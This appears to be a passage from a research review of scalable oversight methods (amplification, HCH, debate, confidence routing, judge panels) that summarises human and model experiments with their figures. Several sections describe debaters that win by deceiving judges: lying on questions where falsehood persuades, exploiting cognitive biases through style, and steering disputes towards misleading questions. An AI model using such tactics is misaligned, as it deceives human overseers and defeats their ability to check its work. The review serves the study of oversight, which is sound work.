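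More recent figures vary with what researchers measure:

- *Pasted or outsourced replies:* *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted replies that they had apparently not typed themselves, despite measures to deter this.
- *Researchers who have noticed it:* Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written replies from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had seen replies generated by language models, and the share was higher among the most experienced.
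- *Automated participants:* Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that found little sign of AI agents on most platforms. The exception was Amazon Mechanical Turk, at 16%, and even there the replies probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots.

The 30% and 9% figures come from different tasks, platforms and detection methods, so the difference between them does not show a trend. They also mostly concern written replies, whereas for a yes-or-no question, clicking at random is quicker than consulting a chatbot.

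People paid to train AI systems also use AI to do the work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for using AI on training work. One worker from the same reporting, quoted in International Business Times, said that people are let go for it "all the time". The accounts don't give a rate, and they concern ordinary training work, so applying them to an oversight protocol is again an inference.

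In amplification, H is supposed to ask the model only subquestions. If H asks it the assigned question and copies the answer, the model trains on its own output and H has checked nothing. A common worry about such training is model collapse, in which a model deteriorates from learning on generated text. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham thinks even 10% human data is enough to avoid it, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But oversight could fail well before the model collapses, because if 90% of the replies came from the model, it would have done 90% of the checking of its own work.

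Showing people a model's suggestion has a similar effect, even when they are supposed to judge for themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, gave some of their 410 annotators labels suggested by a language model. These annotators were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions. Language models then scored higher when the researchers evaluated them against the resulting labels. The tasks were subjective, so people were probably easier to sway than they would be on a trivial question.

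### When the questions are too hard to recognise

One possible remedy is to ask H only about cases where the model is uncertain. This is the idea behind active learning, in which a learner chooses the questions whose answers should teach it the most. Baum and Lang (1992) found limits to this approach in *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*.

Baum and Lang wanted to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits with an algorithm that made up its own questions. Such an algorithm can search for the boundary between two digits by taking a 5 and a 7, asking about an image halfway between them, and using the answer to decide which half to search next. In an earlier test, they had used another neural network to supply the answers, and a network returns a definite answer for any input. When people answered instead, they couldn't reliably classify images such as a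 random-looking blur between a 5 and a 7, and the attempt failed.

A question can also be uninformative because it is too hard for H, which is the opposite of the failure that trivial questions cause. Suppose the model gives each of two answers a 50% probability. If H's reply is right with probability 0.9, it carries 0.53 bits. If H is looking at a blur and is right with probability 0.6, the reply carries only 0.03 bits, which is less than a perfect reply to a question the model was already 99% sure about.

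The trouble arose partly because the algorithm constructed its own questions. Freund, Seung and colleagues noted that most research on query learning at the time used constructed questions. A learner can instead select uncertain cases from a collection of real examples, which avoids blurs that no one wrote. This helps less with a decomposition tree, because somebody has to write the subquestions. A model that searches for uncertain subquestions may produce the verbal equivalent of a blur, such as whether a tram that runs often but late is "frequent" for a rider who isn't in a hurry.

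Asking only about uncertain cases also leaves out cases where the model is confident and wrong. If the model is 99% sure that the upkeep budget includes new vehicles, H is never asked about them. A workable version would have to include some questions on which the model is confident and drop any questions that people can't answer consistently.

### Known-answer checks

A protocol can catch people who have stopped trying by mixing in questions whose answers the designers already know. Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no questions passes ten checks with probability 1 in 1,024. But someone who gives an aberrant reply 1% of the time passes all ten with probability 0.90, so a short series of checks usually misses occasional lapses. It also misses people who use a chatbot, since chatbots usually get easy questions right. In the Prolific data, the participants who had apparently outsourced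 their replies did better than the honest ones.

Checks may do more good by keeping H alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. About half of the students also saw another 50 displays mixed in with these, each containing a T and followed by feedback, which raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with no increase in false alarms. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms.

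In a later experiment with two targets, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra displays. This is a problem for oversight because designers can plant budgets with missing vehicles only if they already know that missing vehicles are a danger, and H may become no better at spotting errors the designers haven't thought of. At the same ratio, a tree with 1,000 leaves would also need 200 extra questions. Paying more for catching rare errors might also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, though how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward.

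### Fixed formats and "not worth asking"

If H can reply only "yes" or "no", H can't add a complaint for the model to imitate. This limits the damage from each bad reply to one wrong answer, but makes the reply harder to find. A reviewer can spot and delete an insult but can't tell a careless "yes" from a considered one. A fixed format also doesn't make H more attentive, and it prevents H from reporting a real problem unless there is a separate place for remarks.

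Designers could add a third option, "not worth asking". The protocol would leave questions marked this way out of the answer training and use the replies to teach whoever splits the questions to ask fewer trivial ones. This would reduce the tedium and the number of easy examples. However, a false claim can look as trivial as a true one, and H could use the option to avoid work, particularly if the pay is the same. Sending a random 10% of the rejected questions to a second person would help discourage this, but a false claim among them would still have at least a 90% chance of going undetected. No experiment on visual search or crowd work tests such an option inside an oversight protocol, so we can only guess how useful it would be.

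### Automatic answers

An ordinary program can safely answer questions like whether 6 is less than 9, but most other easy questions would need a language model. Developers already use models for some of this work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large collection of preference judgments, gave language models nearly the same guidelines as its human annotators, along with up to eight labelled examples. When developers use models openly, they know which labels came from a model, which they wouldn't know if a worker secretly pasted answers from a chatbot. But the labels still aren't an independent check on models.

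Automatic answers would also leave H with a smaller and more varied set of questions, in which false claims might be more common. Whether fewer false claims pass overall depends on how many of them are answered automatically. Suppose again that ten of the 1,000 leaves are false and that H, checking all of them, misses 30% of the false ones, so three pass on average. Now suppose a model approves the 950 that look easy, and H checks the other 50 more attentively, missing only 7% of the false ones. If the model approves two false claims, an average of 2.56 pass in total, slightly fewer than before. If it approves three, an average of 3.49 pass, more than if H had checked everything.

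## Answers that do not improve the output

Whether a model should approve the easy leaves on its own depends on what H adds by checking them. H can answer the assigned question attentively and in good faith without improving the output. In the tram example, this happens when H can't follow the budget and accepts the model's reading of it.

### Measuring the human's contribution

The human's contribution is the accuracy of human and model together, minus the accuracy of whichever does better alone. Many studies report only the gain over the unaided human, which a person can achieve by copying the model's answers. A person who gets 55% of questions right alone gains 18 points by copying every answer from a model that gets 73% right. This gain is larger for people who know less.

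*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes a real case in which people alone scored 55%, the model alone scored 73%, and people working with the model scored 69%. Working with the model raised people's score by 14 points, but the human contribution was −4 points because the model scored higher alone.

Average accuracy can also hide a useful contribution. Suppose a model is right on 90% of ordinary questions but gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000. Someone who catches only the harmful answers raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is too small for any ordinary experiment to detect.

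### Answering or deferring

Suppose the model is right on 90% of questions. H knows the answer to 20% of all questions for certain and defers to the model on the rest. If H's knowledge is independent of the model's errors, accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.92, so H adds 2 percentage points. If H knows only what the model also knows, accuracy stays at 90%. If all of the model's errors fell within H's 20%, accuracy would be 100%. How much H knows therefore matters less than whether H knows the answers the model gets wrong.

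The gain over the unaided human is much larger. If every question has two choices and H guesses when unsure, H alone scores 60%. The combined score of 92% is 32 points higher, but 30 of those points come from the model.

H's contribution also shrinks as the model improves. If H's knowledge is independent of the model's, the contribution falls from 2 points with the 90% model to 0.2 with a model that is right on 99% of questions. H's "certain" answers must also be more reliable to improve the output. With the 90% model, H adds nothing if about one in ten of these answers is wrong, and makes the output worse if more are. With the 99% model, that threshold drops to one in 100.

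### An early positive result

*Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues), an influential early experiment, found a much larger human contribution. It used a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then mark their answers against a trusted key.

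Five people answered four-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection. Five others answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that kept them from reading the whole story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant, then 100 more without it. The table compares their average scores with the best score the researchers got from the model alone.

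| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% | 9.8 points |
| QuALITY | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 9.9 points |

Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. This probably taught them little, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who, when working without the model, did far better than the others. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

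The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their pooled vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, but it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer MMLU conversations went with worse results, although participants had reported that careful questioning helped. On MMLU, for instance, participants asked for facts and definitions before asking about the whole question, or put each possible answer to the model separately as true or false. They averaged 4.5 turns when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that answer-or-defer may explain some of the gain.

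A rough calculation makes this plausible. People who score 57.2% on four-choice questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. If they kept the answers they knew and otherwise took the model's plain answer, which was also right 57.2% of the time, they would score 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score. The close match is partly luck, since people also have partial knowledge and the participants did more than copy the model's first answer. But if the explanation is right, the same people would add only 4.3 points to a model that was right 90% of the time.

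The transcripts don't prove that questioning the model was useless, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whether or not the conversation helps. On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between a conversation's length and its result. They doubt that answer-or-defer would have worked there, since participants hadn't read the story, but participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the text. The gain on QuALITY was about as large as on MMLU, so answer-or-defer explains at most part of the overall result.

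### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which participants were unlikely to know the answers. In the first, they recruited 192 people through Prolific. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then talked to GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

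People scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation, but the model scored 75% by itself, so adding a person lowered the score by 4 points. People who had read both arguments scored 73%, which was not clearly worse than the model, while those who had not read both scored 69%, which was clearly worse. Telling people about a possible bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

People lost those 4 points because they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Of the 768 final answers reported, the model's own answer was wrong in 192 cases and right in 576. People ended up right in 72 of the 192, but wrong in about 100 of the 576.

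In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model itself had given the correct answer during the conversation, so these were not the participants' doing. In another 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself or had worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways. These 40 are better evidence of oversight than the overall score, because participants found something wrong with an answer rather than just knowing a better one.

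The main experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that most but not all of its answers were right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

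People with the list scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 75%, so about 1,700 hours of research produced roughly the same accuracy as copying the model's answers would have.

Participants in this experiment also over-relied on GPT-4, meaning that they trusted it more than its accuracy justified. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many treated finding nothing against the answer as a reason to believe it. One wrote of a legal question that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39% of the suggestions it had listed were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

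These results concern simple protocols, non-expert judges and models from 2023. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-turn debate, which has shown gains in some experiments with human judges. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but non-experts might find the remaining ones even harder to spot.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Similar losses appear in research outside oversight. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 of the comparisons could also be made against AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

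*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar pattern that the same researchers found in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, which is meant for tasks where the model is stronger.

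The newer estimate is uncertain for several reasons. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrank the loss from 0.35 to 0.20. Picking the better of two noisy scores after the fact also tends to overstate that side's performance, which makes the combination look worse by comparison.

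Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This is mildly encouraging for protocols that split questions, but it is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways.

### Passing the question down unchanged

In HCH, a person can defer to a copy of themselves. If everyone in a ten-level tree passes the question on unchanged, the person at the bottom has nobody left to ask and answers unaided. The nine people above relay that answer, so the output is the same as if one person had answered alone, but it takes ten people to produce.

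Passing a question on helps only if the recipient knows something different, and copies of one person start out with the same knowledge. If each copy answers what it knows and passes on the rest unchanged, the copies add nothing. This can happen even when nobody is lazy, because someone who is stuck may think that passing the question to an equally capable copy loses nothing.

In amplification, the same habit means the model trains on its own output, so a model that favours the tram will keep favouring it, whether or not it is the right choice. The model would also match H's replies almost perfectly, which developers could mistake for success.

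Empty delegation is harder to notice when H rewords the question. H might split "Should the city build the tram?" into "What are the relevant considerations?" and "What should the city do in light of them?", but the second question is nearly the same as the original. A protocol can prevent this if it requires some measure of the question's size to shrink at each step. Debaters counting primes, for example, can repeatedly halve the range, but few questions about public transit have a comparable measure of size.

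### Parts as hard as the whole

A genuine split can also leave a part that is as hard as the original question. The hospital leaf could be split into how much time riders save and how many lose their direct route to the hospital. Someone still has to decide how many saved minutes are worth one patient's longer journey, perhaps with less context than the person answering the top-level question had.

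Part of a question can be harder than the whole. A mathematician may be able to prove a theorem easily from a more general result, yet be unable to prove one step in a different proof of the same theorem. Sceptics of decomposition accept that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well. But they object that a general method has to split almost every question it is applied to, and a single part that nobody can split or answer may leave the top-level question unresolved.

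Bowkis and colleagues give an example from alignment research. Suppose the top question is whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One subquestion might be how much researchers can learn about the new system from an experiment on a different model that they deliberately gave a flaw. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

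They reply that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but this isn't always true. Suppose H would judge the whole tram question correctly 70% of the time and each of its four leaf claims correctly 85% of the time. If all four claims are true and H's errors are independent, H approves all of them only 52% of the time. H would need to judge each claim correctly about 91.5% of the time to match the original 70%. In debate, H judges only one leaf claim, so 85% could be an improvement, as long as the debaters can't steer H towards a claim that H gets wrong.

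Good answers to the parts may also be hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that ten papers could all support the claim that a system is safe while sharing an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose the odds of safety start even and each paper alone would double them. Ten independent papers would raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, but ten papers that depend on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence would raise them only to 2 to 1. H could assess every paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

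### Giving raters AI assistance

An assistant model can help H check answers by finding evidence or pointing out flaws. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Average scores can hide this problem. Bridgers (2024) explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that raters may do better overall with help but worse than they would alone when the assistant is wrong.

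In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of help have this effect. They asked raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers compared nine ways of presenting this material against a condition with no assistance, using separate raters for each. Their main results concern the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

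Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time on these sentences. The only help that clearly improved their overall accuracy, to 73.3%, was showing them the search results and selected quotations without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict. With this help, they did better than without help when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong.

Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were correct up to 86% of the time when the fact-checker was correct, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The overall improvement was not statistically significant. Showing raters two opposing write-ups, like a debate with one turn each, neither helped nor hurt, possibly because the raters ignored them.

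In a later round, raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate. Designers may therefore need to keep testing whether their assistant helps.

### Routing questions by confidence

Routing reverses answer-or-defer. The model answers when it is confident, and H answers the rest. This can improve the output even if H is worse than the model overall, as long as H is better on the questions H receives.

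In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, however, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the raters for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 points over the fact-checker alone. When the raters also had the quotations, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, a gain of 3.6 points.

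These figures may be somewhat optimistic. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the result, although a range of other cutoffs also beat the fact-checker alone. Some raters who had quotations may have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice could explain part of the additional 2 points.

Like active learning, routing leaves confident mistakes unchecked. The reported accuracies imply that the fact-checker made about 125 errors on the 1,638 sentences it kept, roughly three-quarters of the errors remaining in the best result. A higher cutoff would send more of these sentences to people, but once the cutoff reached about 0.74, routing to unaided raters no longer beat the fact-checker alone because the raters introduced at least as many errors as they removed.

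## Biased judgments and panels of judges

In the experiments on assisted answering, H was useful mainly when H knew something the model didn't. Debate is meant to work even when H knows less than both debaters. It favours correct answers only if truthful arguments are more likely than false ones to persuade the judge.

### The advantage that truth needs

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) trace this premise to Irving and colleagues and state it as the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) describe it as the assumption that truthful arguments are easier to defend than false ones.

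Let w be the probability that the judge picks the truthful side when both sides argue as well as they can. A debater that gets one point per win and can choose its side averages w points by telling the truth and 1 − w by lying. Telling the truth therefore scores higher whenever w is above 0.5, even if w is only 0.58.

An average w of 0.58 may not be enough. If w is 0.9 on 60% of questions and 0.1 on the other 40%, it averages 0.58, but a debater that can tell the two kinds of question apart will do best by lying on the second kind. An advantage over clumsy liars isn't enough either, because the premise concerns the best case anyone can make for a false answer.

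The two studies, both from October 2026, test different parts of the premise. Carro and colleagues asked whether debate corrects people who start out wrong, and Liu and colleagues asked whether a debater's style can sway people regardless of which side is right.

### Debate and prior beliefs

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it supported exploratory research and then concluded that the idea wasn't viable.

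Each participant first reported a general belief, such as whether humans had ever developed supersonic aircraft, and then chose between the two specific statements. Some participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. Others took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single copy that argued for one statement, which could be true or false. Both groups then chose between the statements again.

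The study kept 507 human judgments across five conditions, but its main result comes from the 92 people in the basic debate condition. The table shows how often people picked the true statement.

| Condition | General belief | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
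| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall rise after debate was statistically significant (p = .028, after correction for multiple tests). It came from 19 people who switched from the false statement to the true one and four who switched the other way. Consultancy changed more minds but did not help, as 16 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. It also raised average confidence by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for debate. Recchia and colleagues similarly found that people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.

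The split by prior belief is less conclusive, because neither group's improvement was significant on its own. People with a wrong general belief still chose the false statement more often than the true one after the debate. Part of their improvement may also come from starting at only 20% correct, since answering again at random would move them towards 50%. But random answering would have lowered the other group's score, and that group improved too.

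A rise from 41.3% to 57.6% also doesn't establish that truth wins more than half the time, because with 92 people, 57.6% is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 67%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a plausible range of about 53% to 64% for the final figure. These combined figures are rough calculations from the published percentages, but they are better evidence that truth had a modest advantage on these questions.

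The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. The final scores differ by about 9 points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size, and the two groups started at different levels. When 89 other people read a debate and then answered a related question it hadn't covered, 58.4% were right, which was not clearly better than guessing.

The task was easier in some ways than the ones debate is meant for. The questions required unfamiliar facts but no long chain of reasoning, and Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without expert review. The debaters also had to defend statements the researchers assigned. A debater that could search for the false claim people are most likely to believe would be a harder opponent.

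### Styles that shift the verdict

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had tended to blame. Both debaters could use only facts from the story. The judges saw only the debate.

For each of the four stories, the researchers made a plain debate and then rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known bias in human judgment. Broadly, the four styles relied on first impressions, flawed but plausible reasoning, technical vocabulary and greater length. They applied each style to the truthful side in half of the versions and to the untruthful side in the other half. With two variants of each version, this made 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The final analysis included 369 people, who each judged one debate and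 earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant on its own, since only 72 to 76 people judged debates in each style. The results don't establish whether some styles work better than others.

The average effect of 8.6 points may not describe either speaker well. It is half the difference between the first speaker's share of verdicts when using one of the styles (66.9%) and when the opponent used one (49.7%). In the plain debates, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts. Compared with those debates, using a style did not help the first speaker but helped the second by about 21 points. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this asymmetry may be due to chance.

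There are three reasons to expect a different effect elsewhere:

- *Screening:* six language models judged every debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a styled debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the styled side and none changed it the other way. An unscreened debate would probably move people less, if the same things sway people and models.
- *No reply to the style:* the opponent's words stayed exactly as they were in the plain debate. The opponent therefore couldn't point out that an argument was padded or fallacious, although debate relies on opponents to expose such flaws.
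- *Few stories:* the interval reflects variation between participants, but not how much the effect might vary with other stories.

A model trained to win debates might do its own screening by keeping whatever styles worked.

Participants were poor at noticing the styles. When asked afterwards, 55% reported bias in the styled debates and 49% in the plain ones. Only 30% of people who read a styled debate correctly identified the side that used the style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a style may protect people from it, but the question came after the verdict, so people may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the styled side were also no better at finding the culprit.

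The side arguing for the truth had no visible advantage in these debates, even without the styles. People who judged the plain debates picked the culprit about 51% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had chosen innocent suspects who looked guilty to readers. Accuracy also varied by story, from 72% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest among participants who explained their verdicts.

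People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories may also explain this gap, since the same side always spoke first in a given story and the truthful side went first in two easier stories.

Liu and colleagues suggest that judges might do better if they focused on certain kinds of evidence. People whose explanations relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But nearly all of these explanations concerned the two easier stories. In the story about a stolen necklace, 85% of people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of those who didn't. In the story about a missing footballer, the figures were 63% and 76%. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might therefore help only when that evidence is decisive.

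### Why both results can hold

Debate can move people towards the truth and still leave them susceptible to rhetoric. Carro and colleagues measured how people's answers changed after a debate between two debaters with the same instructions. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of changing only one debater's style.

Suppose the truthful side wins 57.6% of plain debates and a style raises the win rate of the side using it by 8.6 percentage points. If only the untruthful side uses the style, the truthful side wins 49.0% of debates and loses its advantage. If only the truthful side uses it, that side wins 66.2%. If both use it and the effects cancel, the truthful side again wins 57.6%. The 57.6% and 8.6-point figures come from different questions and different people, so this calculation is only an illustration.

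It does suggest that a style is most harmful when the truthful side can't use it. An honest debater can write at length or use technical vocabulary, but can't rely on reasoning it knows to be flawed. When its opponent does, its only defence is to expose the flaw, so it matters whether judges accept the rebuttal. Neither experiment shows whether they do, because Carro and colleagues did not vary the debaters' styles and Liu and colleagues did not let the opponent respond to the styles they tested.

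### When a majority helps

If individual judges are right only slightly more often than not, a protocol could use the majority verdict of several judges. Suppose three judges each err 30% of the time, independently. All three are wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189, so the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. With five independent judges, this falls to 16.3%. But if the judges always err on the same questions, the majority is wrong 30% of the time however many judges there are.

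Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula for the cases in between. Each question has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Across questions, q follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is a judge's average accuracy, s = 1/ρ − 1, and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. A majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, averaged over q. For judges who err 30% of the time, the formula gives these results:

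| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Wrong majorities among three judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% |
| 0.1 | 23.8% |
| 0.25 | 26.2% |
| 0.5 | 28.6% |
| 0.7 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 30.0% |

Most of the benefit has gone by the time the correlation reaches 0.5, although the protocol still pays for three judgments.

A bigger panel can do worse than a single judge. Suppose 40% of questions are misleading, and each judge gets those wrong with probability 0.6 and the rest wrong with probability 0.1. A single judge is wrong 30% of the time, a panel of three 27.6%, and a panel of seven 28.6%. A very large panel is wrong 40% of the time, because it nearly always gets the misleading questions wrong and the others right. The error rate rises further if debaters can steer the dispute towards misleading questions.

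Rhetoric causes a similar problem, because every judge on the panel reads the same text. In the earlier illustration, a style used only by the untruthful side reduced the share of verdicts for the truth from 57.6% to 49.0%. Majority voting increases the advantage of whichever side a single judge is more likely to pick, so a panel of three otherwise independent judges would pick the truth 61.3% of the time in the plain debate and 48.5% in the styled one.

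### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping answers they had already collected into 72 panels of three judges who had read the same debate. The panels' majority-vote accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028).

Both rises compare groups before and after a debate, so they don't show how much a panel improves on a single judge. For a rough comparison, 324 people judged the same kind of debate, and 58.6% of them were right afterwards. If each judge had that accuracy and their errors were independent, majorities of three would be right 62.8% of the time, very close to the 62.5% observed. But with only 72 groups, the true figure could be from about 51% to 73%, so the result is also compatible with a panel adding nothing.

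The benefit of weighting is even less certain, because the rise from 62.5% to 65.3% is only two more groups out of 72 (47 instead of 45). Even with weighting, panels in which most people had started with a wrong general belief picked the true statement 44.4% of the time after the debate, compared with 86.1% for panels in which most had started with a right one.

Weighting votes in proportion to stated confidence lets one judge at 90 outvote two at 40, which helps only if confident judges are more often right. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, such weighting would often have been sensible. In a pooled sample, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 75.0% among the 27.6% of judgments made with confidence of at least 85.

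Liu and colleagues found that confidence did not predict accuracy. People who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to side with the debater who used a rhetorical style. Weighting votes by confidence could therefore have given more influence to the people swayed by the rhetoric. A protocol that uses such weights would have to check that confidence predicts accuracy on its own questions, and check again if the debaters change how they argue.

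Discussion helped less than voting. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict, and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. When 105 other people each deliberated with two language models that argued for opposite statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance.

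Discussion also makes it harder to use the panel's agreement as evidence. Three judges who reach the same verdict separately each provide some independent support for it, but if two of them changed their minds to match the third, the protocol records the same three votes even though they provide weaker support. Collecting votes before any discussion preserves a record of what each judge concluded independently.

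### Panels of language models

Researchers can test far more panels of language models than of people. In one set of experiments, Carro and colleagues made each panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed two copies to hold one general belief about the topic and the third to hold the opposite belief. Each copy read a debate and gave a verdict, and then the three deliberated.

These uniform panels drifted towards the majority view. Copies in the minority after the debate changed their verdict during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for copies in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Minority copies showed no sign of keeping correct verdicts more often than incorrect ones. Without a consensus rule, copies with the correct belief gave up a correct minority verdict 25.8% of the time, while copies with the wrong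 belief gave up an incorrect one 17.7% of the time, though this difference could be due to chance.

Requiring panels to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, the researchers counted as wrong the 4.1% of panels that never agreed, which could account for most of the drop.

More varied panels did better. With seven judges drawn from five different models, each with its own demographic description, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which was not a significant change. Because the varied panels differed in both models and descriptions, the experiment doesn't show which helped. Increasing panel size from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy.

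Because the beliefs were implanted, these panels are also an unusual model of human panels. Each copy was instructed to hold its belief but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a change of verdict may reflect how the model balanced these two instructions.

Yang and colleagues measured correlated errors without implanting beliefs. They had a model judge the same pair of answers several times, with some randomness in its replies, and took the majority verdict. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Juries that combined different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

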